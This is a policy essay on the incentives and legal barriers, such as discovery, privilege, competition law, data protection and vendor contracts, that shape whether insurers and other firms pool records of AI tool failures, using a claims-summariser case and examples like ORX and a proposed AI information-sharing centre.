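An insurer that tells others about a failing tool bears the whole burden of doing so, while other firms get most of the benefit. Its lawyers may also object. But some organisations have nothing to share because they never recorded their failures. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) cites a GAO finding that four US federal agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. One was the General Services Administration, which negotiates AI contracts for the rest of the government. Competition doesn't explain this gap, since federal agencies have no competitors to hide their mistakes from. Making it safer to share records won't help much in organisations that don't keep them.

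### A game with 20 firms

Suppose 20 firms could each write a report on an AI tool that failed. Writing a report costs a firm 3 units in staff time and legal advice, and the report is worth 1 unit to each of the other 19. If all 20 wrote one, each firm would gain 19 units from the others' reports and spend 3 on its own, leaving it 16 better off.

The table shows what one firm gains in total, depending on who may read the reports and how many other firms contribute.

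| Other firms that contribute | Anyone may read: it contributes | Anyone may read: it doesn't | Only contributors may read: it contributes | Only contributors may read: it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 0 |

If anyone may read the reports, a firm is always 3 worse off for contributing, so firms that consider only their own interests contribute nothing. If only contributors may read them, a firm is better off contributing once at least four others do. But the first firm to contribute has nothing to read and is 3 worse off, so the scheme may never start.

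The scheme needs a founding group, such as five firms that agree to start together. Each would gain 1, and every other firm would then gain by joining. A trade association could also pay firms to join one at a time. The first would need 3 to break even, the second 2 and the third 1, while the fourth would break even without help. The association could therefore start the scheme by spending 6 in total, and the scheme would be worth 320 to the 20 firms once they had all joined.

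Restricting access to contributors shuts out a small insurer that has no time to write a report, even though letting it read the others would add no expense. It also tempts firms to submit a page of platitudes in exchange for 19 useful reports. A pool could send urgent warnings to everyone, reserve the details for contributors, and reject reports that lack basic facts such as the model version and the number of cases checked.

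The rule also can't help if contributing costs too much. If the risk of a lawsuit raised the cost of a report from 3 to 20, a firm would lose by joining even if all 19 others had already joined.

### Do firms learn from other firms' failures?

The game assumes that firms benefit from reading about each other's failures. Kim and Miner (2007) tested this in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, using the survival of US commercial banks as the measure of learning. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it survive more than distant ones did, whether the firm in trouble was another bank or a thrift (a savings institution that mainly makes home loans). Other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures, while thrifts' failures and near-failures had the same effect.

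Local near-failures helped other banks more than local failures did. If the benefit came from picking up a failed bank's customers, failures should have helped more, because a near-failure leaves the competitor in business. Learning is therefore a more plausible explanation, although survival is an indirect measure of it.

In the study of Pennsylvania pizza stores, by contrast, stores learned nothing measurable from those with other owners. This is compatible with the bank finding, because a bank failure is public, whereas a store has no reason to tell a competitor how it makes pizzas more cheaply. The pizza study was also about know-how in general rather than failures. Together, the two studies suggest that firms can learn from others nearby if the information reaches them. Even then they may ignore it, as US airlines did with kinds of near miss that had not yet caused an accident.

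If the banking result carries over, the insurer would learn most from a firm with similar claim files that had the same trouble but rescued its tool.

### Lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, a process called *discovery*. In 2023, the families of two patients sued the health insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an error-prone algorithm to cut off care. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. Lawyers bringing a case like this will ask for any internal count of errors, which gives a cautious company a reason not to count them. Courts in much of continental Europe order far less disclosure, so companies there have less reason to avoid counting errors.

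The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses this problem in health care. If a hospital prepares an analysis of an error for a patient safety organisation and sends it there, the analysis is generally *privileged*, so a patient who sues can't obtain it or use it as evidence. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other documents that the hospital keeps for separate purposes. The supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) also refused to extend it to incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep.

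The Act would cover a hospital's analysis of an AI error but not an insurer's. A similar law for insurers might protect an analysis that the claims department wrote for a pool. It would probably not protect the monthly check, because the department runs it to manage its own tool.

Privilege also doesn't give anyone a reason to report. American hospitals had this protection in 2018, but federal inspectors found that the hospitals' systems had missed about half of the harm events in a sample from that year.

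Legal protection can also be temporary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The law does not help the insurer, because an omission in a claim summary is not a cyber threat. But a firm deciding whether to join a pool for several years would want to know that its protection will last as long.

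### Competition law

Laws against price-fixing also limit what competitors may tell each other. In the US and the EU, competitors can break the law by exchanging sensitive information about prices or costs, even if they never agree on a price.

American regulators once described a safe way for health care firms to pool such information. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The regulators withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it still shows what makes an exchange less risky. Twenty insurers that send equal numbers of checks to an outside body would meet every condition except the one on age. Waiting three months would make the pool a poor source of early warnings, but the age condition may matter less here because omission rates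 are much less sensitive than prices.

Insurers in the EU had a special exemption for compiling joint statistics on risks until it expired in 2017. They now have to judge for themselves whether an exchange is lawful under the general rules.

The bigger risk is probably what people say at the meetings, where a discussion of how often summaries leave out an injury could easily turn into one about how much insurers pay for that injury. Each insurer should also use the pooled figures to decide alone whether to drop a provider, because a regulator might treat a joint decision as a boycott.

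In some industries, companies have recently lost legal cover for meeting to discuss incidents. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new Department of Homeland Security council for companies that run essential services. Its predecessor protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents without worrying about competition law or regulators. The new council's founding document omits those protections.

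### Customer data

Claim files contain addresses, bank details and medical reports, and EU law gives health information extra protection. But organisations don't need to share these files to calculate a pooled failure rate. They can share counts such as "six omissions in 100 checks", which identify nobody unless the category is so narrow that it contains only one or two claimants.

The provider will need some examples to find the fault, but these are harder to share. Deleting a person's name may not be enough, because a rare injury, a date and a small town can together identify them. A handler could instead make up a file with the same structure, such as 40 pages of letters with a doctor's report behind a scanned invoice. If the tool misses the report there too, the insurer can send the made-up file to anyone.

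Data protection is therefore a good reason to keep real files out of the pool but a poor reason to withhold the counts.

### Contracts that restrict test results

Some software contracts contain a "DeWitt clause", which prohibits customers from publishing performance tests. The clause is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. Oracle responded by barring customers from publishing such results without its permission.

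The big cloud companies that sell access to AI models have been less strict. In 2025, Amazon's and Google's cloud terms let customers publish benchmark results if they included everything needed to repeat the test. Amazon's terms also allowed it to test the customer's products in return. The insurer couldn't make a test on real claims repeatable, because repeating it would mean reading confidential files. It could argue that a monthly quality check isn't a benchmark, or that sending two numbers to a closed pool isn't publication, but either argument would depend on the exact wording of the terms.

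OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms that year barred customers from using the services to build competing models, which a claims check doesn't do. Vendors often revise their terms and large customers negotiate their own, so the department would have to read its current contract, particularly the confidentiality clause, which may cover whatever the provider tells it about the cause of a fault.

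This is easiest to solve before the insurer signs the contract. The insurer could ask for a sentence that lets it share error counts, dates and model versions with other customers and regulators. A trade association could draft the sentence and let each member decide whether to use it.

### How banks pool their losses

Banks already share information about embarrassing failures through ORX, a non-profit association that a group of banks founded in 2002. Members report operational losses of at least €20,000 from causes such as fraud, mistakes and computer breakdowns. They use common definitions, and ORX removes the bank's name before giving the data to other members. A bank must supply its own data to see the pooled data, as in the version of the game where only contributors may read.

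Regulators made the data more valuable to banks. Under the Basel II international banking rules, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses, but the model had to account for losses at other banks. Few banks have enough very large losses to estimate their risk from their own data alone. Later rules dropped this use of banks' own models, but ORX has continued, which suggests that members find the data useful for other reasons.

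An insurance regulator could create a similar incentive by asking insurers that use AI in claims handling to compare their error rates with those of others. This would make a shared baseline more useful to each member without requiring any of them to publish their figures. Insurers already have a loss-data association, ORIC International, which dates from 2005 and could be a suitable host for a pool of failure data.

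But ORX's method would miss almost everything that went wrong at the insurer. A claim underpaid by €3,000 is below the threshold, and it isn't a loss to the insurer unless somebody discovers the mistake and the insurer has to pay. The time handlers spend rereading wouldn't normally appear either, because their salaries stay the same. An AI pool could copy ORX's membership rules and common definitions, but it would have to count errors instead of money.

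### A US information-sharing centre for AI

In the US, an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a body through which companies in one industry warn each other about security threats. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House asked the Department of Homeland Security and two other government offices to establish it.

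Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the current centres could handle AI threats.

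The government has meanwhile set up a narrower scheme for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and help distribute patches. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration had set up a group of AI developers and operators of essential services to share such information.

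According to EconoTimes, a separate White House task force on AI met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but there is no sign yet of a new rule or legal protection. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been left out of public discussions of the task force. Experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

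All of this concerns attacks and security flaws, apart from the developers' standards, which concern safety incidents. An insurer whose summaries have got slightly worse would have nothing to send to these bodies. But the technology centre's argument for using existing organisations still applies to the insurer, because a body that already has members, lawyers and a secure way to receive data has solved much of the founding-group problem.

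### The provider as the hub

The most obvious existing organisation is the model's provider. All its customers are already connected to it, so it needs no founding group. It knows when it changed the model and which version answered each request. It can also repair the fault, so a customer can benefit directly from reporting. If a report would probably lead to a repair worth more than 3 to the insurer, the insurer should report even if no other customer does.

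This case supports telling the provider, and the insurer should have done so as soon as it suspected the update. It gives less support for relying on what the provider can see, because the provider's records, like the insurer's usage counts, would not have shown that handlers were rereading the files. The provider could ask an AI model to compare every file with its summary, but many customers would refuse permission, and the model could overlook the same facts. If the insurer bought access through a cloud company, the model's developer might not receive the files at all.

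Wei and Heim argue that information about AI incidents may be scattered along the supply chain, and that a reporting system should collect it from several kinds of people. They give the example of wildlife strikes on aircraft, where air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports in the FAA's database but added information to another 7% that someone else had also reported. At the insurer, the handlers knew about the rereading, the person running the monthly check knew the omission rate, and the provider knew the date of the update.

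The provider also has a conflict of interest, since it sells the model whose faults it would be collecting. Anthropic's detailed postmortems show that a provider can be candid, but the company published them after many users had complained publicly. A provider can't easily tell a customer whether a competitor's model does the same job better.

It would be better if an outside body held the error rates and the provider supplied a dated list of changes. The body would need a named contact at the provider, because otherwise its warnings might never reach anyone able to fix the model.

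### Leaving it to the market

A sceptic could say that none of this is necessary, because dissatisfied customers will switch products and providers will respond. This costs nothing to organise, raises no problems with privilege or competition law, and is hard to fake, since a lost customer costs the provider money. It probably works quite well for programming tools, whose users notice bad results quickly and can change products in an afternoon.

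The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between *exit*, when a customer leaves, and *voice*, when a customer complains. A company learns from exit that something is wrong, but usually not what. The insurer left about eight months after the update and gave no reason. If the provider had 500 similar customers and normally lost five a month, it would hardly notice a sixth departure. By then the provider might already have replaced the model.

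Other insurers learned nothing from the insurer's departure. If the insurer had switched to a competing model instead of giving up, it might have encountered some of the same omissions, because different models share many errors.

Buyers also switch only over problems that affect them. The insurer was paying the handlers, so it noticed that the tool saved no time. It had no such reason to notice underpaid claims, which saved it money. The people who lost money hadn't chosen the summariser and could switch to another only by changing insurer over a fault they didn't know about.

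Competition would work better if buyers could compare error rates, so the market argument partly supports building a shared baseline. An insurer that could see its error rate rising along with everyone else's might have threatened to leave its provider in the third month, when the provider could still respond.

### Confidentiality and the people harmed

Claimants have good reason to distrust these protections. If the insurer analyses the fault in a privileged report, a household underpaid by €3,000 won't find out why, and its lawyer can't obtain the analysis.

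Supporters of privilege reply that the household loses nothing, because without privilege the analysis would not exist. This may often be true of candid accounts of what went wrong, but the insurer was already running its monthly check without protection. If a law let it relabel those results as confidential, claimants would lose evidence and other insurers might learn nothing new. Any privilege should therefore cover only what a firm prepares for the pool. Files, summaries and routine checks should stay open to the courts, much as medical records do under the American patient safety law.

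That still doesn't help people who have no reason to sue. The law could let a firm keep its privilege only if it rechecks the affected decisions and pays what it owes. This would be expensive. If handlers decided 1,600 claims from summaries alone in the two months after the update, rereading those files would take 800 hours and turn up about 96 material omissions. Some insurers would stay out of the pool to avoid the work.

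Admitting mistakes may lead to fewer lawsuits than lawyers fear. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits after the hospitals began disclosing errors and offering compensation. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that disclosure must cause a surge in lawsuits.
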